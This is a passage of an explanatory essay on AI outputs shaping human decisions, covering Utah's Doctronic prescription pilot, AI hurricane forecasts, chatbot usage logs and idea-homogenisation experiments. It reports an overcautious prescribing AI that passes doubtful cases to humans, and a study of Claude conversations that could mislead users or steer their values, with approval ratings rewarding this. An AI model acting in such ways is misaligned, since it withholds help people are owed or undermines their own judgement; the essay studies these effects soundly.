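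Review of Doctronic's prescription renewals also loosens over time. *The Chatbot Will See You Now*, an analysis by the law firm Dinsmore, explains that a physician must verify the first 250 renewals in each class of drugs, after which about 10% of prescriptions get a safety review. A specialist quoted by Drug Topics (2026) says that a Doctronic physician's name appears on each new prescription and will stay there in the later phases, when the AI decides independently. Someone who saw only the prescriptions could not tell whether a physician or the AI had decided to approve them.

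About three months into the pilot, every request still needed a practitioner's authorization, according to the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy's *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement*. Neither the company nor the public had reported a serious safety incident. But since a human had approved every renewal, the lack of reported incidents is evidence about the AI and its reviewers together. Outside testers who tried to abuse the system found potential vulnerabilities. The office did not yet have robust evidence of any benefit.

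Early figures from the State of Utah show that clinicians agreed with the AI as often as they agreed with each other. The AI tended to be overcautious. The state considers this good, but it makes a clean record less informative, because an AI that passes every doubtful case to a human can do well with little information, like the one that always told the repair crew to call the inspector. The state also removed one drug from the list, so the AI now answers fewer questions, but its possible answers to the rest haven't changed.

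Some people who object to a system have no power to refuse it. In April 2026, Utah's medical licensing board strongly recommended suspending the pilot, according to Hooper Lundy's *Utah Medical Board Challenges State's Regulatory Sandbox Program*, but the board could only recommend. The Utah Department of Commerce's *Medical Board Doctronic Response* (2026) notes that 11 of the board's 14 members had signed the letter. In May, the state was still working out what records the AI should see. KSL reports that the state included board members in planning the acne pilot.

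### Forecasts of a storm that cannot hear them

A hurricane forecast differs from a prescription because nothing anyone does with it affects the storm. However much an AI knows about the storm's path, its forecast can have an effect only through the people in the way. The state therefore has to include where those people are as well as where the storm is going.

AI hurricane forecasts contain real information about what storms will do. *AI sharpens hurricane forecasts, but humans still call the shots* (Agence France-Presse, 2026) reports that Google DeepMind's model predicts a storm three days ahead about as well as earlier models did two days ahead. The US National Hurricane Center, which began using AI models in June 2025, counts it among its best tools. *The AI Model that Continues to Blow Away the Competition* (Michael Lowry, 2026) compares the model with the center's official forecasts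 for the 2026 season up to September 6. The model predicted storms' paths better, by as much as 30% at five days, and their strength about equally well.

If the errors keep the same shape and the 30% reduction applies in every direction, the remaining uncertainty about the storm's position falls by log₂(1/0.7) = 0.51 bits in each of two directions, or about 1 bit in total. This roughly halves the area in which the storm is likely to be, which can settle whether to evacuate a city near the edge of that area.

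Lowry's comparison also shows that accuracy was lost between the model's answer and the forecasters' decision. The center's forecasters can consult the model, so they could have matched its accuracy by copying it. They evidently also gave weight to other models and their own judgement, which made the official forecasts of the path worse on average during those months. That might still be a sensible policy, because part of one season includes few storms, and forecasters who copied a single model would have no protection if it failed badly.

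Emergency officials use roads, buses and shelters to act on a forecast, and how much an extra day of warning helps them depends on how long their plans take. Suppose a city needs 60 hours to evacuate, and its officials will act only on a forecast at least as accurate as the old two-day one. With the old models, they would start 12 hours too late. With a three-day forecast of the same accuracy, they would have 12 hours to spare. A town that needs only 10 hours would have had enough time either way.

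Forecasters, officials and residents can each decline to act, and their refusals affect different numbers of people, from one family that stays at home to a whole city when an official orders no evacuation.

A forecast does not affect the storm, so researchers can run an old model and a new one on the same storm and see which predicted it more accurately. They cannot make the same comparison for people's responses, because nobody can observe how many residents of an evacuated city would have left without the order, or how many would have died if they had stayed.

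### What chatbot logs record

Ordinary chatbots can give almost any answer, and it usually reaches the user without going through a physician or forecaster. Their operators have records of what people ask. *How People Use ChatGPT* (Chatterji, Cunningham, Deming and colleagues, 2025) used automated classifiers to label messages from about 1.1 million sampled conversations, so that no researcher had to read them. It classed 49% of messages as "asking", in which the user wants information or advice, 40% as "doing", in which the user wants a finished piece of work such as an email, and 11% as "expressing", with no clear request.

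The chatbot has more influence over the wording of what follows when a message is classed as "doing", because the user may pass the output on unchanged. But in about two-thirds of the writing requests, users asked ChatGPT to edit, translate or comment on text they had supplied, so much of the information in those answers came from the user, as when the crew typed switch positions into its question.

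These categories show what people requested, not whether they gave up their own judgement. In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma, McCain, Douglas and Duvenaud (2026) looked for that directly in 1.5 million conversations with Anthropic's Claude. They used classifiers to search for exchanges that could lead users to form false beliefs, adopt value judgements that are not their own, or act against their values. Severe cases made up fewer than one in a thousand conversations, but were considerably more common when people discussed relationships and other personal matters.

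Some of those users asked Claude to write entire messages to partners or relatives and then appeared to send them word for word. The person who receives such a message is a second recipient of Claude's answer, who may not know that an AI wrote it and can respond to the message but cannot refuse the advice behind it.

Users gave higher approval ratings to conversations with more potential for this kind of harm. Ratings are therefore a poor guide to whether an answer left the user in charge, and training models to earn approval might make the problem worse.

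On a service with 100 million conversations a day, a rate below one in a thousand could still mean up to 100,000 severe cases daily. But Sharma and colleagues measured potential rather than outcomes, because a log normally ends before the user acts. It records an action only if the user comes back and mentions it, and people who regret following advice may be more likely to do that than people who ignored it. The log also doesn't show what would have happened if the user had asked a friend instead.

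### Do users become more alike?

When many people consult the same AI, their decisions may vary less as a group, as with the bank's million customers. Researchers have not measured this entropy reduction in everyday use. The nearest evidence comes from experiments on whether AI help makes people's ideas and writing more similar. Most of these represent each text's meaning as a vector and calculate how closely the vectors point in the same direction.

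Meincke, Nave and Terwiesch (2025), in *ChatGPT decreases idea diversity in brainstorming*, applied this measure to ideas from earlier experiments. In 37 of 45 comparisons, people who used ChatGPT produced less varied ideas than people who did not. One task was to invent a toy that involved a brick and a fan. Among the ChatGPT users, 94% of the ideas overlapped with someone else's, and nine people independently gave their toy the same name, "Build-a-Breeze Castle". The people who worked without ChatGPT all had distinct ideas.

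The direction of the change can matter as much as its size. In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances* (2025), Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha asked 118 people from India and the United States to write about topics such as food and festivals, with or without AI suggestions. With the suggestions, Indian participants wrote more like Americans. Entropy alone would not show which group had moved towards the other.

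Another experiment found the opposite effect on diversity. In *How AI Ideas Affect the Creativity, Diversity, and Evolution of Human Ideas*, Ashkinaze, Mendelsohn and colleagues (2025) asked more than 800 people to think of new uses for everyday objects after seeing examples. Some saw only ideas from earlier participants, while others saw a mixture that included ChatGPT's ideas. When many of the examples came from ChatGPT, the group's ideas became more varied, but individual ideas were no more creative.

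The two results are compatible because the baselines differ. The toy inventors without ChatGPT had no shared source of ideas, so giving them one made their ideas more alike. Ashkinaze and colleagues compared AI examples with human examples, so everyone in their experiment had seen other people's ideas, and the AI's added some variety. Whether a chatbot makes its users more alike in ordinary life therefore depends on what it replaces. It may do so if they would otherwise have thought alone, but perhaps not if they would have copied the first search result.

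Similarity between texts is also a rough substitute for entropy. Two cover letters can share most of their phrases and apply for different jobs. For decisions with distinct options, researchers could count how often two random users pick the same one. If 1 in 50 pairs match, the entropy of a user's choice within that group is at least log₂ 50 ≈ 5.6 bits. If access to the AI raised the rate to 1 in 5, that minimum would fall to 2.3 bits. A fair test would assign access at random and have everyone decide at about the same time, since news or a sale can also make people choose alike.
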